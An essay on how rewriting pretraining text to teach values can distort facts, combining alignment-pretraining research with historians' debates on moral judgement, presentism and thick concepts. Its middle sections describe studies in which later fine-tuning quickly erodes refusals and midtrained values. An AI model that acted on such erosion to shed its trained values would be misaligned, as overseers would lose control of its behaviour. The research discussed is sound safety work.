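# Factual distortion when pretraining text is rewritten to carry values

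## How values are written into training text, and what can go wrong with the facts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first and longest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the model learns to make these predictions from a very large corpus, mostly web pages. Before pretraining, some developers use an existing language model, the rewriter, to rephrase or annotate part of that corpus. They originally did this because web text is messy and good text is scarce. More recently, some of them have also wanted the corpus to teach values, for instance that cruelty is wrong or that dangerous requests should be refused. The rewriter has to preserve the facts in a document, because the new model will learn about the world from the version it is trained on.

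### What a model learns from its text

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. At every position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log p. The penalty is 0.69 if p was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call the result "an extremely powerful 'auto-complete' tool".

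This penalty is the same for a fact, a guess and a moral verdict. All three are strings of tokens, and the model does best by matching how often each one turns up in a given context. Suppose ten pages describe the same event, and all ten put "probably" in front of its cause. The lowest penalty comes from predicting "probably" at that point nearly every time. If a rewriter drops the word from six of the ten, the best prediction falls to 40 percent. (A real model takes in far more context than this, so it might learn to drop the hedge only where the prose looks like a rewrite.)

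Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, when developers give selected data extra weight. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used roughly the final tenth of pretraining for it. Post-training follows and turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training on chosen examples, and usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its answers. Most developers have taught values during post-training.

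### Why developers began to rewrite the web

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave the practice its present form in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B, a fairly small instruction-following model, paraphrase pages from a public web crawl in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, and question-and-answer. They mixed the rewrites one to one with the originals so that the new models would still be trained on typos and untidy prose. Pretraining was about three times faster. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because they had found that the rewriter often lost information when paraphrasing longer passages.

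Maini and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives truthful answers. Models trained only on rewrites scored 44.0 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for models trained on the original pages and 40.6 percent for models trained on both. They suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions. If so, it changed what the pages claimed, in this case for the better. Yet they also compared a thousand rewrites with their sources, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and concluded that the rewrites kept the meaning and added no information. That is hard to reconcile with corrected misconceptions, but a measure of overall similarity may well miss such corrections, because a false sentence and its correction can share nearly all their words.

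A shortage of text soon became the stronger motive for rewriting. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a projection that developers will exhaust the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, and note that quality filters often discard up to 99 percent of what web crawlers collect. They had a much larger model work out the purpose of each mediocre page and then write a better version. About 82 percent of the rewritten text in their final mix came from pages that a filter would have discarded, and their largest models gained an average of 2.5 percentage points across 22 tests. Maini and colleagues had wanted the rewriter to contribute only style, but this method deliberately draws on the rewriter's own knowledge, so some claims in the rewritten text have no source in the original page.

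By 2026, rephrased datasets had grown much larger. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced FinePhrase, which contains 486 billion tokens of rephrased text. Other work, including *RePro* (2025) and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), trains the rewriter itself to stay close to its source.

### The case for putting values in early

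In the conclusion of *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues looked beyond style and wrote that synthetic text allows "baking in desirable attributes such as fairness", and so offers another way to align models with human values.

Teaching values through chosen text is an older idea. At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on eighty questions, with answers that expressed a set of positions they had written down beforehand. Human raters judged that the fine-tuned models matched those positions better, and the largest models improved most. Solaiman and Dennison drew on American and international human rights law for the positions and described the result as "one cultural lens". Under the heading of injustice, they wrote that "Primary topics for historical accuracy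 will necessarily have a Western bias", since the dataset would be in English, and they listed the transatlantic slave trade, the Holocaust and the Trail of Tears among suitable topics. They also ran eighteen tests to see whether the models had lost any ability. Thirteen tested arithmetic, and only one, a trivia quiz on which the score rose slightly, tested mainly factual knowledge. None examined how the models described history after fine-tuning.

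Values that take only eighty examples to instil may be just as easy to remove. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), fine-tuning against the direction of post-training quickly moved models back towards the behaviour they had acquired in pretraining. Even fine-tuning without malicious intent, such as on school mathematics, can weaken a model's refusals. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use mathematics fine-tuning to test for this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

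Aydin and colleagues liken late alignment to "putting lipstick on a pig". They want values in the corpus from the first token, and propose having existing models rewrite the training data as the experience of a single narrator. In one of their examples, a kind grandfather teaches forestry in place of a dry encyclopedia entry and includes lessons about stewardship. They aim to make knowledge, skills and values "intrinsically much harder to separate". If this works, the model's knowledge of forestry will also be harder to separate from the grandfather's opinions. Aydin and colleagues discuss several difficulties with the plan, including the choice of values and the volume of text, but they don't discuss factual error in the rewrites.

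Deleting harmful text also removes the knowledge in it, and may make a model less safe. Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only safe text. The others also saw rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, starting at different points in training. Before any post-training, the safe-only model was the least safe under ordinary sampling. It answered 6.0 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the model that had the rewrites from the start answered 12.7 percent correctly. Deletion alone may not explain this gap, because a model that received the rewrites only after 60 percent of training scored 5.8 percent. The models also saw different amounts of synthetic text, and Sam and colleagues credit the quality of that text for the gains in ability. The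 results are therefore consistent with the claim that filtering loses knowledge, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

Evidence is mixed on the other half of the case, that early values last. Tice and colleagues found that their gains survived post-training, as did Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of midtraining documents tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and plain profit favoured the same ship. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.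 That figure dropped to 13 percent when 164 of the fine-tuning decisions, or 2 percent, favoured profit over the charter.

The same model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. It had retained the content of the documents but stopped acting on it. Baines and colleagues used an invented world and added the documents late, so values that run through the corpus from the start may last better. Still, their result suggests a risk in rewriting factual text, because later training might wear away the values and leave the altered facts in place.

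### Four ways to do it

A hypothetical local-history page contains the sentence "In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, probably on the advice of its treasurer." A developer wants to use the corpus to teach that nobody should lose a home over a debt.

The developer can filter out the page, so the model learns nothing from it, good or bad. Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI systems out of their corpus. Their filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and the share of misaligned choices in their test scenarios fell from 45 to 31 percent.

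A developer can have a web page rewritten so that, for example, a teacher tells a class how a town once drove out families who owed money and why that was unjust. Such a value-carrying rewrite should convey both the message and the source's information. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages this way for their SafeLM project.

Another method keeps the page word for word and inserts a reflection, which is a short moral comment such as "No debt justifies making a family homeless." Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this to about a tenth of their documents in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

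Finally, the developer can leave the page unchanged and add new documents about the value, such as a story in which an AI system that manages housing declines to draw up an eviction list. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of their corpus. They did no filtering, and misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, along with stories of admirable AI systems. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the same approach to a more contested value, compassion for animals.

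Each method affects the facts differently. Filtering removes them in bulk. A comment leaves the source's claims intact but adds a second voice. Added documents leave existing pages unchanged but can introduce falsehoods. Those of Tice and colleagues included invented news articles and research papers that reported things AI systems never did, whereas the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* were plainly fictional. Only rewriting changes the source's own sentences, and it can introduce outright errors or distort the facts in other ways.

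### Five ways a sentence can change

| Kind of distortion | What becomes of the Marrenfeld sentence | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | In the eighteenth century a town council expelled families for unpaid debts. | The town, the year, the number and the treasurer have gone. |
| Addition | In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, probably on the advice of its treasurer. Many died that winter. | The deaths have no basis in the source. |
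| Contradiction | In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, probably against the advice of its treasurer. | The treasurer has changed sides. |
| Changed certainty | In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, on the advice of its treasurer. | A likelihood has become a fact. |
| Changed framing | In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld committed a grave injustice: it expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, probably on the advice of its treasurer. | Every claim survives, but a verdict now introduces them. |

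Fidelity is the degree to which a rewrite keeps its source's claims without adding to or contradicting them. Omission, addition and contradiction all reduce it, and a reader who compares the two texts claim by claim has a fair chance of catching them. Changed certainty is easier to miss because it can involve changing only one epistemic marker, a word such as "probably" or "disputed" that shows how certain a claim is. A rewrite that changes the framing can still get a perfect score on a claim-by-claim check.

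A moral purpose plausibly makes all five more likely. A lesson about debt doesn't need the exact year, so a rewriter with limited space may drop it. The rewriter may also include deaths in the snow because they strengthen the lesson, and leave out "probably" because it weakens it.

How much these distortions matter depends on what else the corpus contains. If it still includes the original page, or other pages that describe the same event, the model can learn the year the rewrite left out. For an obscure event described on only one page, the rewrite may be the model's only source.

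### Three questions about the finished model

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. If rewriting removes hedges from the training text, a model trained on it could learn to sound surer than the evidence allows.

A rewrite can pass anachronistic moral judgement by applying a later period's moral standards to the past, or crediting past people with those standards, without saying so. A model trained on many value-carrying rewrites might generate the claim that the councillors of Marrenfeld violated the families' human rights, as though the councillors had held that idea and ignored it.

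Rewritten text can also confuse what is or was the case with what ought to be. Asked whether landlords evict tenants over small debts, a model might reply that every tenant has a right to a secure home. That doesn't answer the question, even if one agrees with it.

A model can fail any one of these and pass the other two. A model that states the treasurer's part as certain, without moral comment, is only overconfident. Another might give that claim 70 percent, be right about such claims 70 percent of the time, and still condemn the council by present standards. A calibration test would miss this because it compares confidence with an answer key, and the key contains no moral verdicts. A search for anachronism would miss the reply about tenants, which doesn't involve the past. A calibration test might miss it too, since the model could give a well-judged probability when asked for one and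 offer the ideal only when asked in ordinary words.

The three overlap. If a model writes that the councillors knew they were violating human rights, it makes a factual claim about what people believed in 1764 and also judges them by a later standard. A historian would mark the claim as false, and if the model assigned it high confidence, the error also worsens the model's calibration.

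## What historians say about moral judgement in accounts of the past

Historians would agree to remove a false claim about what the councillors of Marrenfeld knew, but they disagree about whether to remove the condemnation too. They have argued since at least the 1890s over whether an account of the past should also judge it, and much of the argument is about how a moral purpose affects the accuracy of the account.

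### Acton's demand and Butterfield's reply

Lord Acton's *Inaugural Lecture on the Study of History* (1906) is the best-known argument that historians should make moral judgements. He gave the lecture in 1895 as the new professor of modern history at Cambridge, and urged his audience "to suffer no man and no cause to escape the undying penalty" that history can inflict on wrong. He thought the weight of opinion was against him, although The Spectator endorsed his advice four days after the lecture.

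Acton objected that historians excuse a murderer by citing his times, his class, his teachers and the movement he followed, until "not a culprit is left for execution". His example was the crusaders who took communion and then spent the day killing Jews. Writers who wanted to make the Middle Ages acceptable to modern readers avoided calling these men fanatics or hypocrites, because that would have conceded a point to Voltaire. So refusing to judge is also a bias, in favour of the people the historian is trying to help readers understand. Where the evidence left room for doubt, Acton preferred being too severe to being too indulgent, because severity at least did not damage principle.

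In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield called history "whig" when it was written as a story of progress towards the present, with the friends of progress as its heroes. His last chapter is largely a reply to Acton. Butterfield granted that Acton had found the real difficulty, which is that even after a historian has explained everything about a person's upbringing and times, the question of moral responsibility remains, and no document can settle it. But Acton's only answer was to lean towards severity, which Butterfield thought amounted to saying "Better be unjust to dead men than give currency to loose ideas" about morals.

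Butterfield illustrated the difficulty of moral judgement with two sixteenth-century queens. Mary Tudor persecuted Protestants in England, while Catherine de' Medici sought toleration in France. Persecution is easy to condemn in any century, but it is much harder to say how far Mary was to blame for it in an age that regarded it as a duty, or how much credit Catherine deserves if she simply cared less about religion. The sources show what each queen did and help to explain why. Butterfield argued that historians who go on to apportion blame have left the only subject in which they have any special skill.

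### How a verdict chooses the facts

Acton quoted with approval the maxim "Beware of too much explaining, lest we end by too much excusing." Butterfield took this as advice to stop the research early, at a point where the historian "shall choose not to explain, but shall merely declare that there is sin".

Moral judgement can distort an account even if every sentence in it is true. Once a writer decides who was in the wrong, evidence about that person's circumstances looks like an excuse, so the writer gives it less room or leaves it out. The remaining evidence makes the verdict look obvious, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

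Butterfield also noticed that whig historians tended to turn disputes over policy into moral contests, which made for a stronger story. They were selective in their indignation, and could forgive the private life of the whig politician Charles James Fox while condemning the repressive policy of his rival, William Pitt. Butterfield links the fault to abridgement. Someone who has to fit several centuries into a textbook must discard most of the evidence, and tends to keep whatever points towards the present. A rewriter that has to turn a long web page into a short lesson is in much the same position.

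Butterfield thought the remedy was to put things back in their context. A historian shows readers that Magna Carta, which they tend to think of as an early statement of their own liberties, was a feudal document in a feudal setting, with implications they hadn't expected.

Marc Bloch, the French medievalist, made a similar plea in *The Historian's Craft*. According to The Freethinker, he wrote the manuscript in 1941 and 1942, before he joined the Resistance. The Gestapo murdered him, and his colleague Lucien Febvre published the unfinished book in 1949. Bloch was tired of historians who wrote for or against the leaders of the French Revolution, and begged both camps, "for pity's sake, simply tell us what Robespierre was." Understanding Society's *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020) says Bloch saw the historian's central task as understanding and explaining the past. He feared that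 the habit of judging eventually destroys even the wish to explain. Yet in *Strange Defeat*, written in 1940, he was scathing about the French high command, whose failures he had seen as an officer.

Butterfield returned to the subject in "Moral Judgments in History" (1951). He argued that a historian does more for morality by describing a massacre in concrete detail than by condemning it.

### What neutral wording can hide

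That advice assumes that a historian can describe a massacre without judging it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted this in "Historical Inevitability", a 1953 lecture. He was mainly arguing against determinism. As Maar explains in *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History*, Berlin thought that if causes fixed everything people did, moral responsibility would be empty and historians would have to revise much of their language. He also held that historians are more than chroniclers and need to make moral judgements. The ordinary words for what people do to each other already carry an assessment, and a historian who removes them all changes the account and may make it worse.

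In *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), the philosopher Roy Bhaskar credits Berlin with an example. Of a country under Nazi rule, one could write that it was depopulated, that millions of people died, that millions were killed, or that millions were massacred. All four statements are true, but the first is compatible with emigration and the second with an epidemic. "Massacred" is the most condemnatory of the four and also the most informative, because it conveys that the killers acted deliberately and that their victims could not defend themselves. A rule that strips out morally loaded words would therefore remove facts along with the verdict. (Philosophers and journalists have their own long dispute about such words.)

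Butterfield could accept much of this. He allowed historians to report that Napoleon lied and that Mary persecuted, and even to call someone a coward or a fanatic if the evidence supported it. He objected to going further and deciding how guilty the person was. So the two men were closer on vocabulary than their slogans suggest, though it is hard to see how calling a man a coward could be pure description.

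The fullest recent defence of moral judgement in history is *History and morality*, by the genocide historian Donald Bloxham (2020). He argues, against majority opinion in his profession, that value judgements about the past are legitimate, often unavoidable and frequently important. In a review of the book, Martinat notes that some historians state their judgements openly, but that judgement also enters through wording and, harder to detect, through the choice of which context to supply. Butterfield's link between selection and judgement also supports Bloxham's case, because if selection can convey a judgement, leaving out the explicit one doesn't make an account neutral.

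Bloxham also answers the claim that explanation leaves no room for blame. According to Gilbert's *The Same World for All of Us*, Bloxham treats historical context as one cause of an action, and argues that historians should still hold past actors responsible rather than blame their cultures. On that view, sixteenth-century assumptions help to explain Mary Tudor's persecutions, but she is still responsible for them. Acton and Butterfield both assumed that explaining a deed weakens the impulse to condemn it. Acton concluded that historians should beware of explaining too much, and Butterfield that they should stop condemning. If Bloxham is right, historians don't need to limit their explanations or give up condemnation.

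Butterfield's own writing suggests how hard it is to abstain from moral judgement. Gottfried finds a whiggish spirit even in the book that attacked whig history, where Butterfield describes constitutional government and religious liberty as the joint achievement of all humanity. *Whigs and Stories* (Jardine, 2003) quotes his later claim, in a 1949 book, that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything" around it. These lapses support Bloxham's point that judgement is hard to avoid, but they don't show that it is harmless or that historians should stop trying to correct for it.

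The case against moral judgement is strongest when the judgement affects which facts the historian selects. A verdict that follows a full account and is clearly marked as one leaves the reader free to disagree. Butterfield would still call it a waste of the historian's time, but it doesn't distort the account. He was harsher about historians who behave like expert witnesses, "offering opinions concealed within their evidence". Acton also objected to tampering. In the same lecture he told historians to ask first whether they were reading a passage as its author wrote it, because transcribers, editors and censors "have played strange tricks". A model trained only on a rewritten page cannot make that check.

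### Three things that historians call presentism

Presentism is the usual name for reading the past through the concerns of the present. Anachronism is the broader term for putting anything, whether a wristwatch or an idea, in a period where it doesn't belong. Critics use "presentism" for at least three practices, only some of which involve getting the facts wrong.

In the first century AD, the Roman landowner Columella wrote a farming manual that includes advice on managing slaves. He says he excused a slave woman with three sons from work, and freed one who had more. He adds that such justice and care by the owner do much to increase the estate. A modern writer might treat this in the following ways.

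| What the writer does | A sentence about Columella | Is it a factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns the practice now | Columella's scheme was wrong, because it made a woman earn her freedom by bearing children for her owner. | No. A reader can reject the verdict without disputing any fact. |
| Describes it in a modern concept | Columella used incentives to raise the birth rate among his slaves. | Only if the concept implies something untrue. |
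| Credits him with a modern view | Columella freed these mothers because he believed that slavery was unjust. | Yes. He held no such belief. |

Acton and Butterfield were arguing about moral condemnation. A condemnation may be unhelpful or unfair, but a discovery about Rome could prove it false only if it rests on a mistaken account of what happened.

Modern concepts are a harder case. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, argued that a historian shouldn't say that people meant or did something if they could never have come to accept that description as correct. Columella had no statistics on births, but if someone had explained the idea of a birth rate, he could have recognised a description of his scheme that used it. The term "racial slavery" would have puzzled him, and it would also mislead modern readers, since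 the Romans enslaved people of many origins rather than one race. Skinner accepted that an observer may sometimes explain people's behaviour better than they could themselves. An economic historian can therefore calculate the return on Columella's scheme, provided they don't present the result as what he had in mind.

Crediting people with a view they didn't hold is always a factual error, because it is a false claim about what they thought. It is also an easy mistake to make, as with Columella, who does speak of justice. Someone who wants the passage to teach that slavery is wrong could focus on that word and miss that he was recommending justice as good for the estate.

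The evidence shows that Roman views on slavery varied. The philosopher Seneca told slave owners to remember that their slaves were human beings, but did not suggest abolishing slavery. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as contrary to nature but still treated it as law. In the late fourth century Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in the Greek-speaking part of the empire, preached a sermon that attacked the ownership of people as such. Romans did not generally condemn slavery, then, but at least one person in their empire did. A model that had learned never to attribute modern-sounding values to people in the past would misrepresent Gregory's views.

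One sentence can also combine these practices, as the sentence about the councillors of Marrenfeld did. Tests of anachronism in language models therefore need to score the verdict and the claim about beliefs separately, since only the claim about beliefs can be checked against the sources.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to withhold even honest condemnation of very remote societies. He called his view the relativism of distance and set it out most fully in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The view depends on whether a society's outlook is a real option for us, meaning that we could adopt it without deceiving ourselves or losing our grip on reality. Nobody today could take up the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams argued that we are not obliged to judge outlooks this distant as right or wrong, but that we cannot avoid judging the outlooks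 of people we have to live with.

Williams was less sure that distance excuses injustice, and he left open the possibility that considerations of justice apply even to distant societies. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he argued that most Greeks regarded slavery as necessary rather than as just. They could see that being enslaved was a disaster for the slave, but they couldn't imagine doing without slaves, so they hardly considered whether slavery was just. This describes their attitude more exactly than "they thought it was right" or "they knew it was wrong". Acton would not have accepted Williams's relativism. He cited the historian J. A. Froude's view that opinions and manners change while the moral law does not. But someone who agrees with Acton about the moral law can still agree with Williams about what the Greeks believed.

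### The quarrel over James Sweet's column

American historians argued over presentism again in 2022. James Sweet, a historian of Africa and president of the American Historical Association, complained in his column in Perspectives on History (2022) that the discipline increasingly read the past "through the prism of contemporary social justice issues". He wrote that such history often ignores the values people held in their own times. He also noted that between 2003 and 2013 the number of doctorates on topics after 1800 rose 18 percent, while the number on earlier topics fell 4 percent. On 19 August he added an apology for the harm the column had caused, particularly to Black colleagues. Some critics called for his resignation, according to the Stanford Humanities Center.

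In the column, Sweet described a tour he took of Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading depot in Ghana. The tour was aimed at African American visitors, although less than one percent of the Africans who passed through Elmina had arrived in North America. The guide did not mention warfare or slavery among Africans. Sweet also wrote that the film *The Woman King* seemed to suggest that the rulers and female warriors of Dahomey, a West African kingdom, had fought the European slave trade, when they had promoted it. He accused conservative Supreme Court justices of selecting historical evidence to suit their rulings on guns and abortion.

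These cases differ in kind. On Sweet's account, the guide and the justices left things out, as Butterfield would have predicted. The film, if Sweet read it correctly, shows a slave-trading state opposing the trade, which is a factual error. Sweet also mentioned school boards that had objected to the wording of a curriculum based on *The 1619 Project*, a work of journalism about slavery in American history, because it called the founders owners of "forced labor camps". Whether that modern description of a plantation is fair depends on what it implies about plantations, and the founders' own name for them doesn't settle the question.

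In a reply invited by Perspectives on History, the historian Priya Satia pointed out that Sweet had accused his profession without naming one historian who had done what he described. The only "presentist" book he named was *The 1619 Project*, and professional historians had filed briefs against the justices' version of history. Satia also thought Sweet had misunderstood his model, a 2002 essay by Lynn Hunt, an earlier president of the association. In her reading, Hunt was worried about feeling morally superior to the past, and Sweet showed some of that superiority himself when he treated antiracism as a product of today, since Indian rebels had expressed their fury at British racism in 1857. Satia argued that people with little power sometimes held values closer to ours than their rulers did, and that a historian who considers only the rulers' views will make the past look more foreign than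 it was.

Others took positions in between. In a letter to the magazine, Mondschein (2022) agreed that historians should interpret the past within the worlds of the people who lived in it, but thought that historians' own biases would always affect their questions and answers. Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) described the column as interesting, but also as repeating arguments that everyone in the profession had heard many times.

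Satia was right that a film, a tour guide and some judges can't show what academic historians do. But they do show how popular accounts go wrong when written for a present purpose, and a web corpus probably contains much more popular history than academic history. Satia's point about the less powerful also matters when correcting such accounts, because a developer who told a rewriter to remove every modern-sounding value from a page about 1857 might remove the rebels' actual grievance.

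### Zhu Xi's retelling of a chronicle

In eleventh-century China the scholar and official Sima Guang compiled the *Comprehensive Mirror for Aid in Government*. According to TAMIU, it covers 1,362 years, from 403 BC to AD 959, in 294 sections. Another thirty sections examined inconsistencies. About a century later the philosopher Zhu Xi and his students retold the chronicle in the *Outline and Details*, first published in 1219. Zhu Xi thought the original was too long for ordinary readers and disagreed with it about which dynasties were legitimate.

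Lee (2009), in *Making Moral Decisions*, describes the new book's layout. Each entry opens with the Outline, a short statement of an event in large type. The Details follow in smaller type, mostly copied from Sima Guang. Some entries also have Comments, in which thinkers of Zhu Xi's school and others assess what people did. The book thus combines a rewritten summary, much of the original text and added moral comment. Today's developers tend to use these as separate methods.

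Lee compared the Outline with the *Record of Great Events*, by Zhu Xi's contemporary Lü Zuqian, to see what the Outline leaves out. Both books drew largely on Sima Guang, so differences between them mostly reflect their authors' choices. Lee looked at the years from 209 to 202 BC, when the Qin dynasty fell and the Han replaced it. In Lü's version, the Qin conscripts poor men as garrison soldiers, Chen Sheng rebels, and people across the country kill their officials and join him. The Outline reports that Chen Sheng rebelled and made himself king, but omits the conscription and the wider revolt. Lü later records that a Qin general used pardoned convicts to defeat a rebel army of hundreds of thousands. The Outline records only that the Qin sent the general and that the rebels retreated. It also leaves out a series of changes to laws and institutions that Lü carefully listed.

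Zhu Xi made these cuts on purpose. He thought Lü's approach encouraged people to think only about results. Lee argues that without causes and institutions, the Outline directs the reader's attention to individuals and whether they acted well. Much of the missing material was still in the Details, in smaller type, so the cuts changed the emphasis of the whole work more than its content. But someone who read only the large type would have learned hardly anything about the causes of events.

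The Comments supplied a different kind of cause. Lee examined seven that Zhu Xi's circle added for this period, and in five the commentator uses moral principles to explain events as well as to judge them. In these explanations, the Qin fell because it could never have ruled with benevolence, and Liu Bang, the founder of the Han, won because he publicly mourned a murdered emperor and so made his cause righteous. The commentator Hu Yin considered this mourning the most important event of the war. It may well have brought Liu Bang allies, but the commentators assumed that people support a good ruler, so they could treat their view of what should succeed as an explanation of what happened.

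Moral verdicts could also affect the choice of a single verb. Zhu Xi had a rule that when a traitorous official died, the entry should use the plain word for "died". Di Renjie had helped to bring about the restoration of the Tang dynasty, but he died in the service of Empress Wu, who had displaced it. Zhu Xi had serious doubts about classing him as a traitor, but applied the rule because he couldn't think of a better way to record the death. The book also uses the same plain word for loyal men, with no blame intended. In 1265 a follower of Zhu Xi's school produced a set of "General Rules", presented as a guide to which words conveyed praise and which blame, and for centuries most scholars used it as a key to the book. A later scholar, Lü Kun, counted 776 discrepancies between the key and the text. Lee is persuaded by the arguments that the key was a forgery. Readers who relied on it would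 have found condemnation in sentences that only stated a fact.

The *Outline and Details* was very popular from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. A French translation shaped European ideas of Chinese history until the sinologist Otto Franke set out its shortcomings in 1930. Lee attributes the collapse of the book's reputation to its strong ideology and "its many factual errors", but does not list the errors. Lee also quotes a modern verdict that it was "a book of morality but not history", but thinks this undervalues the book, because Zhu Xi wanted readers to practise making moral decisions in real situations and gave them the context to do so. The case is good evidence that a moral purpose can determine what a historian omits, but weaker evidence that the purpose caused the errors, because several people compiled the book and Zhu Xi never finished revising it.

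Zhu Xi grew more cautious in later life. Hu Yin's comment on Empress Wu listed nine crimes and criticised the Tang for not executing her. When students asked Zhu Xi about this, he replied that people living centuries later, with only the histories to go on, couldn't see the situation well enough to decide.

### Weems and the cherry tree

Mason Locke Weems, an American clergyman and travelling bookseller, distorted the record in a simpler way. George Washington died in December 1799, and the next month Weems sent the publisher Mathew Carey a plan for a biography that would show Washington owed his rise to his great virtues. Like Zhu Xi's commentators, Weems had settled on virtue as the cause of success before he considered particular events.

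The first version of Weems's biography of George Washington appeared in 1800 without its best-known story, which Weems added in the 1806 edition. In it, six-year-old George damages his father's favourite cherry tree with a hatchet and confesses because he cannot tell a lie, and his father embraces him instead of punishing him. Weems attributed the story to an unnamed elderly lady who had spent time with the family as a girl. Historians have found no other evidence for it and generally regard it as an invention.

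In the Outline, Zhu Xi teaches his lesson mainly by leaving things out, and a reader can recover many of the omissions from the smaller type or from Sima Guang's history. Weems added a scene to George Washington's childhood, about which very little evidence survives, so his readers had nothing to check it against. Schoolbooks repeated the story for generations as an example of honesty.

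## Facts and values in language, journalism and science

Weems thought children should be honest, and most people would agree. But the value of honesty doesn't make it more likely that George Washington admitted damaging a cherry tree. Philosophers have mostly studied the opposite step, from facts to a moral conclusion.

### From "is" to "ought" and back

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem in Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* counts the paragraph among the most talked-about in the book. Hume noticed that writers on morality would make observations about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He thought "ought" introduced something new, and that these writers needed to explain how it could follow from statements that didn't contain it.

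The council of Marrenfeld expelled about forty families for unpaid debts, but that fact alone doesn't show that the council did wrong. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that nobody should lose a home over a debt. Once a writer states the premise, readers can accept the history and still argue about the morality. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought nobody could derive an "ought" from an "is", or only wanted writers to show how they had done it. In 1964 the philosopher John Searle attempted such a derivation, arguing that someone who promises to pay five dollars has taken on an obligation and so ought to pay. Critics replied that his argument depends on the unstated premise that people ought to keep their promises.

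A value-carrying rewrite can also move from a value to a fact, such as from the claim that landlords shouldn't evict tenants over small debts to the claim that they don't. This is much harder to defend than the reverse. The philosopher Susan Haack, whom Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) quote in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, wrote that statements about what is desirable or deplorable "could never be evidence that things are, or are not, so".

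### Words that describe and judge at once

Hume's gap is harder to spot in a word like "cruel" than in a sentence containing "ought", because "cruel" condemns a person and also partly describes what the person did. Philosophers call such words thick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts them with thin words such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", which evaluate without describing much. "Massacre" is thick, as Berlin's example of the occupied country showed. "Exploit" is also thick, at least when applied to workers rather than to resources such as coal, because it implies that one side took unfair advantage of the other's weak position.

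Separatists hold that a thick word combines a neutral description with an attitude, and that a careful speaker can separate them. R. M. Hare thought that someone who rejected the attitude could still pick out the same actions with a neutral word. Simon Blackburn argued that the attitude often comes from the speaker's tone, not the word's meaning. For instance, people can say "fat" with contempt, but the word still describes a body shape.

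Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name, doubted that their descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated so easily. Pulling the wings off a fly, hiding a letter from a prisoner and mocking a stammer are all cruel, but neutral descriptions of them have little in common. An outsider who couldn't grasp why people care about cruelty would struggle to predict what else they would call cruel. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam added that historians use the word to explain events, for example when they write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a related proposal, that "brutal" relates to "bad" as "red" relates to "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can define it as being coloured plus some other property.

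Blackburn had a good reply to the argument about outsiders, which was that the things people find funny have no neutral feature in common either, yet amusement is still a reaction to a joke. Willemsen and Reuter describe *Separability and the Effect of Valence* as the first empirical study of how ordinary speakers use these words. As the title suggests, the results depended on whether a word expressed praise or criticism.

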